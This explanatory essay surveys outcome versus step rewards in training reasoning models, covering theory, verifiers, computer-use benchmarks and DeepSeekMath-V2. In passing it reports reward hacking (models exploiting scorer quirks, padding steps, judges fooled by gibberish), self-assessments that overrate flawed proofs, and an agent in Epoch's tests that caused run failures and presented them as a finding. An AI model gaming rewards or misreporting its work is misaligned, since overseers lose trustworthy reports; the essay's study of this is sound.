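$H$ is the number of steps in the task and $n$ is the number of attempts. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions the learner considers, and the theorem assumes the true one is among them. $C$ measures coverage as the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes an action in any situation more often than the policy that collected the data.

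To keep this bound constant as the task gets longer, $n$ has to grow in proportion to $H^3$, so a task ten times as long could need 1,000 times as many attempts. This growth is steep but polynomial in the length of the task, while the usual worry about outcome rewards was that the number of attempts would grow exponentially. In this sense, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision.

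Total rewards can show the value of individual steps because different attempts pass through the same situations. If two attempts reach the same point by different routes and then finish identically, any difference between their total rewards comes from the routes.

Language models rarely provide such comparisons, because a model's situation includes everything it has written so far, and two attempts that diverge almost never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a related training method. If each token counts as an action, the data essentially has to cover whole attempts. Suppose a new policy makes each of 100 choices twice as often as the old policy did. In a task where situations recur regardless of earlier choices, $C$ would be 2. For whole attempts, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest for the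 token-by-token reasoning that R1-Zero learned.

Their second result concerns step rewards computed from outcomes. The advantage of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is the change in expected final reward, assuming that some policy $\mu$ acts from then on:

$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

$V^{\mu}(s)$ is the expected reward before the action and $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ is the expected reward after it. In the example with eight completions, they are about 0.75 and 0.125, and subtracting the first from the second gives step 4 an estimated advantage of −0.625. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a process reward model, because the policy with the highest expected total advantage also has the highest expected original reward.

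If a model starts a reasoning problem with a 50% chance of success, the changes in that chance at each step, called advantages, must add up to +0.5 over a successful attempt and −0.5 over a failed one. The summed advantages therefore rank whole attempts exactly as the outcome reward does, and differ from it only in how they divide the credit among the steps.

This guarantee doesn't hold when the reward is the expected success itself, $Q$, as it is with soft labels. A model that earns 0.75 for every step from a promising position could raise its total by adding pointless steps. If the reward were the advantage, those steps would earn zero because they don't change the expected success. Jia and colleagues construct a task where rewarding $Q$ produces a policy that scores at least a third of a point below the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

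It is still unclear how much step rewards help in practice. The theorems ignore how much computation training takes, and a saving that looks minor in theory can decide whether a company can afford a training run. PRIME's 2.5-fold reduction in training steps is compatible with both results. The result about totals also assumes a fixed dataset, while R1-Zero and PRIME kept generating new attempts as they learned, a case Jia and colleagues left to future work. The advantage theorem needs accurate estimates, and its guarantee weakens as errors grow or tasks get longer.

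### Outcome training can teach a model to judge steps

A separate step scorer is less useful if outcome rewards already teach a model to recognise bad steps. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which a judge must find the first wrong step or decide that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, had higher F1 scores than every dedicated step scorer in the comparison.

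These models differ in size and training, and the reasoning models can think at length before judging, so the scores alone don't show what caused the difference. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with outcome rewards. Its ability to judge steps improved along with its ability to solve problems, and often sooner.

They also used a 72-billion-parameter step scorer to choose among 64 solutions to each problem from R1 or QwQ. On two AIME exams and a Chinese olympiad, it did exactly as well as a majority vote. QwQ did slightly better when it judged its own solutions, scoring 90.0% instead of 86.7% on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem out of 30. On one hard olympiad problem, QwQ approved 55 of its 64 solutions, but only two of those were right. These experiments tested ways of judging finished solutions, as did Lee and colleagues' comparison across 14 subjects,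 where the standard step scorer had no advantage outside mathematics. Neither study tested step scores as a reward for training.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) turned the observation into a training method called TIPS. The model reads a solution, writes out its thoughts, labels every step and then predicts whether the solution is correct. Only the final prediction earns a reward. If checking the steps carefully improves the predictions, training should reinforce it.

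With only 3,200 solutions, each labelled right or wrong as a whole, TIPS raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench:

| Judge | Source of its training signal | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | Outcome labels | 85.2 |
| QwQ-32B | Mainly outcome rewards | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mainly outcome rewards | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Sampled completions and a stronger model's labels | 78.3 |
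| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Implicit scorer, 4 billion parameters | Outcome labels | 41.5 |
| *Math-Shepherd* scorer, 7 billion parameters | Sampled completions | 31.5 |

The implicit scorer is the type PRIME uses, but Fan and colleagues trained it on a fixed dataset. Its low score suggests that token rewards can help a model learn even if they don't reliably locate its mistakes. Written reasoning was crucial to TIPS. In a test with another version of the Qwen model, outcome training added 13.9 points when the judge reasoned in writing and 0.7 when it gave its labels immediately.

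TIPS worked less well for agents, which carry out tasks by using tools over many turns. Fan and colleagues measured how often a judge found the first mistake in an agent's work, and TIPS raised the average by 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models. On one set of question-answering tasks, the largest model's score fell by 3.2 points. An agent can fail because it omitted an action, collected too little evidence or explored unproductively, without taking any step that is clearly wrong. In such cases, knowing that the task failed does little to help the judge learn which steps were bad.

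Fan and colleagues express this condition as a lower bound on what the judge's written thoughts $Z$ reveal about the correctness of the steps $Y$:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ \ge\ H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

$R$ is what the judge has extracted from the solution before it starts thinking. $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome $D$ at that point, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the entropy of the judge's final error rate. $H(D \mid Y, R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the judge were also told which steps were correct. Suppose both outcomes initially seem equally likely, so $H(D \mid R)$ is 1 bit, and the judge ends up with a 10% error rate, so $H_b(P_e)$ is 0.47 bits. If the steps fully determine the outcome, as they nearly do in mathematics, $H(D \mid Y, R)$ is zero and the thoughts must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If $H(D \mid Y, R)$ is 0.5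 bits instead, that minimum falls to 0.03 bits.

Outcome training can also make a judge worse at assessing steps in mathematics. An older Qwen model kept getting better at predicting outcomes, but its judgement of steps peaked early and then deteriorated. Fan and colleagues think it had found a shortcut for predicting which solutions were wrong.

### Training on step rewards

Two studies from 2026 directly compared training on step rewards with training on outcome rewards. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters and the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. Their step reward was the share of a solution's steps that matched the calculations in the dataset's reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. Training on this reward alone gave 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for outcome rewards.

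Mixing step and outcome rewards gave 61.1% accuracy when step rewards had 90% of the weight and 57.4% when the weights were equal. With 10% of the weight on step rewards, accuracy fell to 49.3%, below the result for outcome rewards alone. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of reward conflicted.

A program computed these step rewards, but it relied on worked solutions rather than just an answer key, so it needed more human input than PRIME. Such a reward also penalises valid solutions that take a different route from the worked one. The model became more accurate, but its reasoning didn't clearly improve. On 45 test questions, 22% of the solutions from the model trained on step rewards were logically well formed, compared with 40% after outcome training. The model trained on step rewards often repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation.

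*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step rewards more sparingly. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt fails. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this happened on 41.7% of MATH problems at first, and still on 39.3% after one pass through the problems. VeriGate uses ordinary outcome rewards when a group of attempts contains both successes and failures, and uses a step scorer only when all the attempts fail.

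In that case, each step receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the attempt. The algorithm then turns these sums into advantages in the same way that GRPO does with rewards. Suppose two failed attempts have these step scores:

| | Step scores | Sums | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 1.7, 0.8, 0.1 | +1.67, +0.17, −1.00 |
| Attempt 2 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.2, 0.3, 0.1 | +0.84, −0.67, −1.00 |

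VeriGate encourages the good beginnings and discourages the bad endings, so the model can learn from two failed attempts. However, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that adding up imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors and lets a model exploit steps with inflated scores. VeriGate limits this risk by using the scorer only when the checker can't distinguish between attempts.

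Agrawal and colleagues report relative gains averaging about 20% across six tests for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. A corrected version of GRPO that uses only outcome rewards achieved more than half of the smaller model's gain.

In the same experiments, Agrawal and colleagues also trained models without a checker, replacing the outcome reward with the product of the step scores. The smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% with outcome rewards, while the larger model lost only about a point on average. In a separate run on hard problems, the step scorer's ratings rose quickly but correctness stayed nearly flat. A different step scorer rated the resulting solutions very low, which suggests that the model had learned the first scorer's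 quirks.

The comparisons of training so far are:

| Study | Model and test | Outcome rewards only | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, MATH | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of seven tests | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| Palandye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average of six tests | 24.8% | 27.8% |
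| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, average of six tests | 42.0% | 43.6% |

Step rewards helped in all five cases, even though mathematics and code are easy to check. This is some evidence against the cheap-checker reading, on which step rewards should return mainly where checking is hard. But the models were small, and none of the comparisons measured how the advantage changes as training computation grows. The largest gain came with the smallest model and rewards based on worked solutions, where Sutton would expect human knowledge to help most. The results are compatible with the bitter-lesson reading, since computation produced most of the step signals.

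### Will value functions return?

In an October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy compared learning from outcome rewards to sucking supervision through a straw, a complaint close to Ord's, and objected that training reinforces even the wrong turns in a successful attempt. He didn't think step rewards were an easy remedy, because developers would probably use language models to judge the steps. He described a case in which such a judge gave perfect scores to solutions that ended in meaningless strings of letters.

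Step rewards also directly shape a model's written reasoning. If the model learns to write whatever its judge scores highly, that reasoning becomes a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the researchers behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, was more optimistic about learned step signals. In his own interview with Patel that November, he predicted that companies would use value functions to train language models, if they weren't doing so already. A model might spend a thousand steps on an approach before recognising that it leads nowhere. With a value function, training could immediately penalise choosing that approach. Patel raised the difficulty of learning such a function for long chains of reasoning, and Sutskever replied that it might be hard but deep learning could do it.

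The published experiments give his forecast little support so far. In DeepSeek's small test, PPO worked best when it relied fully on the final reward. Cui and colleagues found that adding a conventional value model to outcome rewards didn't help, as average accuracy was 35.8% with it and 36.0% without it. Accuracy was 36.6% when they used PRIME's scorer as a value function and 37.8% when they used it to supply step rewards instead. All of these models were small, however, and a value function that is hard to learn at 7 billion parameters may be easier with a larger model and more data.

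Sutskever said that whatever a model can learn with a value function, it can also learn without one, only more slowly. The advantage theorem is consistent with this, because accurate advantages leave the best policy unchanged and can only make it easier to find.

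## Computer use: when a task can be checked but not repeated cheaply

Training on outcome rewards requires many attempts and a way to check them. In mathematics and code, both are easy to get, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. In *computer use*, a model operates ordinary software and websites, often by reading the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Here an attempt can be easy to check but hard to repeat. A program can usually check whether an order on a shopping site went through, but no shop will let a model place the same order ten thousand times for practice.

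### The verifier's law

Jason Wei gave the cheap-checker reading its best-known form in July 2025. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
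2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. The checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Most benchmarks lack the fifth property because each answer is either right or wrong, but Wei notes that averaging many such results gives a continuous score. One problem that has all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. Google's AlphaEvolve worked on this problem by proposing candidate solutions and testing them.

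Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved them. But he observes that benchmarks without the first four properties tend not to become popular. This weakens his case, because researchers then have much less evidence of how AI progresses on tasks that are hard to check.

In *Verifiability*, Karpathy (2025) made a similar argument that November. He wrote that traditional software automates what programmers can specify, while trained networks automate what someone can verify, because a model can practise such tasks. For practice, the environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. For tasks that don't meet these conditions, developers have to rely on imitation, which he considers weaker, or hope that skill generalises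 from other training.

The last of Karpathy's conditions is about checking, and the other two are about repetition. Wei's list doesn't include repetition, although he says in his essay that speed of iteration is critical.

### Why attempts have to be repeatable

In his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why computer use had improved so much more slowly than coding when its results are so easy to check. He argues that a task has to be *grindable* as well as easy to check, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves identically every time. A thousand coding agents can each get their own copy of the same software project, but if a thousand agents tried the same checkout on Amazon, the company would detect and block them.

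Wei treats being able to verify solutions as equivalent to being able to create a training environment. If Patel is right, the two are different, and even a perfect checker is of little use to a developer who can make only a few attempts.

Live websites also change between attempts, which makes each reward less informative. Suppose a model handles a purchase correctly 80% of the time, but the item is out of stock on half of all attempts, whatever the model does. The model then succeeds on 40% of attempts and fails on 60%. Training discourages all of those failures, even though the model did everything right in two-thirds of them. Over thousands of attempts this noise averages out, because correct attempts still succeed more often than faulty ones. A simulator that starts with the same stock every time removes the noise.

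Checking and repeating can each be easy or hard:

| Task | Automatic check of the result | Cheap, identical new attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes | Yes |
| Buying an item on a live website | Yes | No |
| Buying an item on a copy of the website | Yes | Yes, once someone has built the copy |
| Winning a court case | Yes, after months or years | No |
| Writing an essay | No | Yes |

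Patel's hardest examples are building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably and helping a candidate win an election. Each has a fairly clear result, but the attempt has to take place in the real world, and the result may take years to arrive. Nobody can rerun a trial with a different opening statement to find out whether the change matters. R1-Zero learned by comparing 16 attempts at the same question, whereas a lawyer gets one attempt at each case. Patel acknowledges that learning in a changing world that can't be reset is a well-known open problem in reinforcement learning.

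Step rewards wouldn't easily remove the need to repeat a task. Sampling completions from an intermediate step, as in Math-Shepherd, requires even more restarts than an outcome reward does. A learned value function could help because it can score progress without a restart, but it would first have to learn from similar cases.

### Copies of websites and the newest results

Developers can make computer-use tasks repeatable by building working copies of websites and office applications. When Patel wrote, he considered this too labour-intensive to scale. He expected rapid progress once models could write faithful copies themselves, which would also give them good practice in coding.

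For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab and its collaborators built 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, to use in place of live ones, which change their layout, block bots and can't be reset to an earlier state. The 108 tasks involve work such as filing an expense claim using a tutorial, receipts, bank records and an email that arrives partway through. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld.

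Scores on the short tasks are no longer low. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) had Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August on the maintained version of the original test, against a human baseline that gentic.news gives as 72.4%. On the long tasks, a leaderboard kept by Steel.dev lists these results, where a completed task is one that passes every check and the partial score gives credit for passing some:

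| Model and who ran it | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, benchmark's developers | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic (modified tasks and grading) | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The tasks and grading changed between versions of the benchmark, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But comparisons by a single company show the same trend. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model had a partial score of 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark, has more than a thousand tasks from 55 professional fields. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), agents use real software in Windows and Linux environments that can be recreated exactly,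 and graders compare the resulting files with hidden references. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% on the current version.

The lag that Patel set out to explain has narrowed, roughly as he predicted. But these scores don't show how the companies trained their models, and better copies of websites are only one possible cause. Patel named two other obstacles, the shortage of good visual data in pretraining and the number of tokens that video takes, about a million an hour.

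Long computer tasks are also harder to check than his examples suggest. XLANG Lab and its collaborators wrote an average of 27 checks for each task. A coding agent generated tests of the grading, two people independently worked through the task, and several leading models attempted it to expose loopholes. For example, if a task asked for the shortest walking route and the grader looked only at the places along the way, an agent could get credit for a driving route. About 12% of the total score still depends on a model's judgement. Slow progress on long tasks may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of checking them, which fits the original reading that AI improves where answers are easy to check.

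This effort produces a more informative outcome reward. The checks apply to the final state of the computer, so an agent can take any route, and nobody has to judge its steps. If developers trained on scores like these, an attempt that passed 20 of 27 checks would get a higher reward than one that passed five. GRPO could then learn from a group in which no attempt finished the task. VeriGate uses a step scorer in that situation.

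Even when the environment can be copied, each attempt costs money. Steel.dev lists a cost of about $2,750 for running GPT-5.5 through the benchmark, or roughly $25 a task. By DeepSeek's estimate, R1-Zero's training cost about 4 cents per attempt. A company training its own model wouldn't pay commercial prices, but even at a tenth of the price, an attempt would cost more than 60 times as much as one of R1-Zero's. Time is less of a problem, because at 40 minutes per attempt, 10,000 copies of the environment could run 5.3 million attempts, the number R1-Zero made, in about 15 days.

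The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* failed mostly by forgetting constraints, missing messages that arrived during the task, guessing when they should have asked the user, and submitting work without verifying it, rather than by clicking the wrong button. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. A copied website can expose such mistakes, but the model can't tell from a low score after 300 steps which forgotten constraint caused it.

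### Uneven ability

If checkers and repetition matter as much as Wei, Karpathy and Patel think, models should be much better at tasks that have both. Karpathy uses this to explain why progress is "jagged", with rapid gains in mathematics and code and slower ones in creative and strategic work. In a 2026 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he contrasted ChatGPT's voice mode, which makes mistakes on easy questions, with OpenAI's Codex, which can spend an hour restructuring a code base. Willison notes that voice mode runs on a much older model, which weakens the comparison.

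Epoch AI ran a better test, using tasks its own staff do regularly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the work by the standards they apply to employees. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgement or infer a style from examples. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. A checker that only confirmed that the code ran and the report was complete would have missed the error.

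The models may have scored 65% by meeting the easier criteria, so the score doesn't mean that they are two-thirds of the way to doing the job. If a person had submitted this work, all of it would have needed revision or been unacceptable. However, Hong and colleagues had already dropped one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try.

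*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. So strong results on benchmarks, most of which are easy to check, don't guarantee work an employer would accept.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their early tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced. That is good evidence of a gap, but showing that it is growing would require repeated measurements, which they plan to make.

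Performance has risen quickly on one set of tasks even though they have no automatic checker and people must judge the results. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People compare each result with a professional's work and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out and that Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. Kapoor and colleagues could still be right, since the gap between automatically checked and human-judged tasks can grow while performance on both improves.

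The reason for the unevenness is harder to establish. Companies choose which tasks to train on, and they have put a lot of effort into coding. Open-ended tasks also tend to be longer and depend more on context that the model hasn't seen. A model could be bad at research planning for any of these reasons, and comparing its scores on different kinds of work doesn't show which ones apply.

### Does skill transfer to tasks without checkers?

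According to Patel, the leading laboratories are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of different environments will produce general problem-solving skills, such as recovering from errors and making progress on a vague assignment for weeks. A model with those skills could learn an unfamiliar job from the material in front of it, much as an employee does in the first six months, so it could be useful in court without training on thousands of practice lawsuits.

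If the bet is right, the view that outcome rewards depend on easy checking will be correct about where they can train a model directly but wrong about how far the benefits extend. Patel calls this an open empirical question. He sees a discouraging hint in a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may get worse on contexts longer than those they trained on. If skill doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, Patel reasons, it may not carry over from office tasks to running a company. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

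DeepSeek's results for R1 include a small test of transfer. The first round of reinforcement learning, on reasoning problems, raised the model's win rate on open-ended requests by about six points and barely changed its score for following instructions. The later stages, which included general examples and preference rewards, raised both scores much more. Some skill may have transferred, but most of the gain came from training aimed at those tasks. Cheng and colleagues' two models learned from the same mathematics problems but often diverged on other tasks, which also suggests that transfer is unreliable.

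Both experiments used a much narrower range of problems than the laboratories do now, so they are a poor guide to what training on thousands of environments could achieve. The Remote Labor Index is a more relevant test, and scores on it have risen, as one would expect if transfer worked. But the newer agents also had better supporting software, and developers now train on some open-ended work using rubrics and other judged rewards, so the gains could have come from transfer, the software or this additional training.

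### Environments built by people and by models

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a supply chain of companies making environments for training AI models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the billions of dollars spent on expert-written questions and reasoning to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers encoded specialists' knowledge by hand. On this view, outcome rewards have brought back the practice Sutton warned against.

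Patel took the effort as a sign that models were not about to learn on the job as people do. If they were, developers would have little reason to train each skill in advance. He gave the example of a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and the model would need another round of training. He conceded that teaching common tools once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn them separately.

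The best reply for the bitter-lesson reading is that models can build the environments themselves. More computation could then solve the shortage of checkable, repeatable tasks. A reader commenting on Patel's essay described a large group of AI agents that notices it lacks a skill, does the work of thousands of engineers to build environments for practising it, and trains on them. The group might need a thousand times as much experience as a person but could still learn faster, because tens of thousands of copies would be gathering it. The reader made an exception for winning a war, because the group can't send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

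In mid-2026 language models weren't yet good at writing computer-use tasks, at least for *OSWorld 2.0*. A model asked to propose tasks produced unrealistic files, unrelated operations strung together, and grading that invited reward hacking because it overlooked other valid solutions. Trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. Coding agents were more useful for testing the graders. Newer models may do better, and copying a known application is easier than inventing a realistic task, because the original shows what the copy should do.

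Patel takes the idea further in his June essay and calls it "dreaming". An agent would use computation to build a simulation of what it has encountered at work, then try different strategies in it. His precedent is EfficientZero, a program that plays dozens of imagined games for every step of a real Atari game and would probably beat a novice if each had two hours to practice. He thinks that if dreaming worked for office jobs, it would become another way to turn computation into ability, alongside pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. He also calls it much more speculative, because the world is much harder to simulate than a game.

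The difficulty is greatest where people decide the outcome. A simulated court needs simulated judges, witnesses and opposing lawyers, and its verdict is only as reliable as the simulation of their behaviour. A model trained there could learn arguments that persuade only the simulated judge. Correcting the simulation would require real cases, which are slow and can't be repeated. Patel expects models to get at least some of that real experience through ordinary use. A person would give a thumbs up or down after a week's work, and self-distillation would update the model's weights with what it had learned.

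## DeepSeekMath-V2: judging whole proofs when a final answer is not enough

Mathematics also includes work that an answer key can't check. If the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, the question already gives the conclusion, so there is no final answer to match. A valid proof could rewrite the expression as n(n + 1) and point out that one of two consecutive whole numbers is always even. A program that looked only at the last line would accept this proof, but it would also accept an attempt that tried n = 1, 2 and 3, got 2, 6 and 12, and concluded that the result holds for every n.

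Bad reasoning can lead to a correct numerical answer, as in the flawed solution of 2x + 3 = 7. DeepSeek and the Kimi Team both left proofs out of their training in January 2025, but DeepSeek returned to them that November. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted incorrect proofs with obvious logical flaws. DeepSeek needed a way to judge proofs before it could train a model to write them.

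### Training a verifier on expert grades

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from contests on Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. One of its existing models wrote candidate proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then graded a random sample on a three-level scale:

| Score | Standard | Example for n² + n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete and rigorous, with every step justified | Factors it and explains why one factor is even |
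| 0.5 | Sound overall, with minor errors or missing details | Factors it and calls the result "clearly even" |
| 0 | Fatal errors or severe gaps | Tests three values |

(The examples are illustrations, not DeepSeek's.) A proof that relies on a published result must also prove that result to score 1.

DeepSeek used these grades to train a *verifier*, a model that reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws and gives a score. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier's reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, provided its output follows the required format. The reward is 1 when the two scores match, 0.5 when they differ by one level, and 0 when the verifier gives a score of 1 to a proof the expert scored 0.

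This reward has the same weakness as an answer key. A verifier could give a flawed proof the right score, list flaws that don't exist, and still earn the full reward. DeepSeek therefore had experts grade some of the verifier's analyses and used those grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented reasons no longer earned the full reward.

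On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the meta-verifier rated the analyses, and the verifier was trained to earn high ratings from it. DeepSeek doesn't say how many proofs or analyses the experts graded, so readers can't compare the human effort with the 800,000 step labels in PRM800K.

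### A reward for accurate self-assessment

The model that writes proofs, called the *generator*, learns by reinforcement learning with the verifier's score as its reward. When DeepSeek asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. DeepSeek therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

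$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,q$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $q$ is the meta-verification rating of its written self-assessment. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. If $q$ is 1, the possible rewards include:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
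| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model gets a small reward for recognising a bad proof and a much larger one for repairing it, so its best strategy is to look for flaws and fix them before giving its final response.

The formula also lets GRPO, which DeepSeek used here too, produce a training signal when every attempt at a question fails. The failed proofs can still earn different rewards because some of the self-assessments will be more accurate than others. That signal teaches the generator to judge its work but doesn't directly teach it how to prove the theorem.

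### Replacing the graders with computation

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new graded examples to keep up. Human grading became slower as the problems got harder. To help the experts, DeepSeek had the verifier analyse each proof several times, and it noticed that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. It then automated the grading:

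1. The verifier analyses a proof many times independently.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a flaw several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, that score becomes its grade.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof gets a 1. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to an expert.

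In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. DeepSeek checked some of the automatic grades and found they agreed well with expert judgement.

Repeated analysis helps when the verifier misses flaws at random. If each analysis has a 10% chance of spotting a subtle mistake, eight independent analyses would find it 57% of the time, and 64 would find it 99.9% of the time. But if the verifier has never learned to recognise that kind of mistake, all 64 will probably miss it, and the bad proof will enter the training data with a perfect grade.

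False alarms do more harm as the number of analyses grows. If the verifier wrongly objects to a sound proof 5% of the time, only about 4% of sound proofs will pass 64 independent analyses, compared with 53% if it does so 1% of the time. DeepSeek required a proof to pass all 64 in its hardest tests, so it needed a verifier that rarely reports flaws in sound proofs.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) builds on this approach with a verifier that was also trained using a meta-verifier's ratings. The verifier accepts a proof only if it passes all of eight separate analyses. Its F1 score on held-out proofs was 82.1, well above that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its training still depended on expert judgements, because the meta-verifier compares each analysis with experts' findings.

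### Olympiad and Putnam results

DeepSeek tested the final model on recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, an undergraduate contest in North America:

| Contest | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors on the other | 98.3% (118 of 120 points) |

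Both olympiad scores are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. The results came from a very large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. In every round, it took the 64 best proofs and revised each one eight times, each time in response to a different analysis, preferably one in which it had found flaws. This produced 512 revised proofs per round. The search stopped when one proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds, so the model could write more than 8,000 revisions for a single problem.

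Experts recruited by DeepSeek graded the proofs that the model rated highest. The problems had been public for months, so the model's training data may have included solutions to some of them. These conditions make the scores hard to compare with those of human contestants, but they don't account for the quality of the proofs. On problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real flaws in its own attempts, so the training in self-assessment seems to have worked.

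The other comparisons are less independent. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school contest, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas without revising its proofs. But DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and DeepSeek had trained the model to score well on that verifier. DeepSeek's experts also graded the model on IMO-ProofBench, DeepMind's set of 60 problems. It beat DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half.

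### Judging the steps without scoring each one

DeepSeek judged the reasoning in proofs, as the cheap-checker reading predicts for work without an answer key. The verifier's written analysis discusses the important steps, but the verifier gives the whole proof a single score. The reward can therefore depend on whether the steps are right without each step being scored separately.

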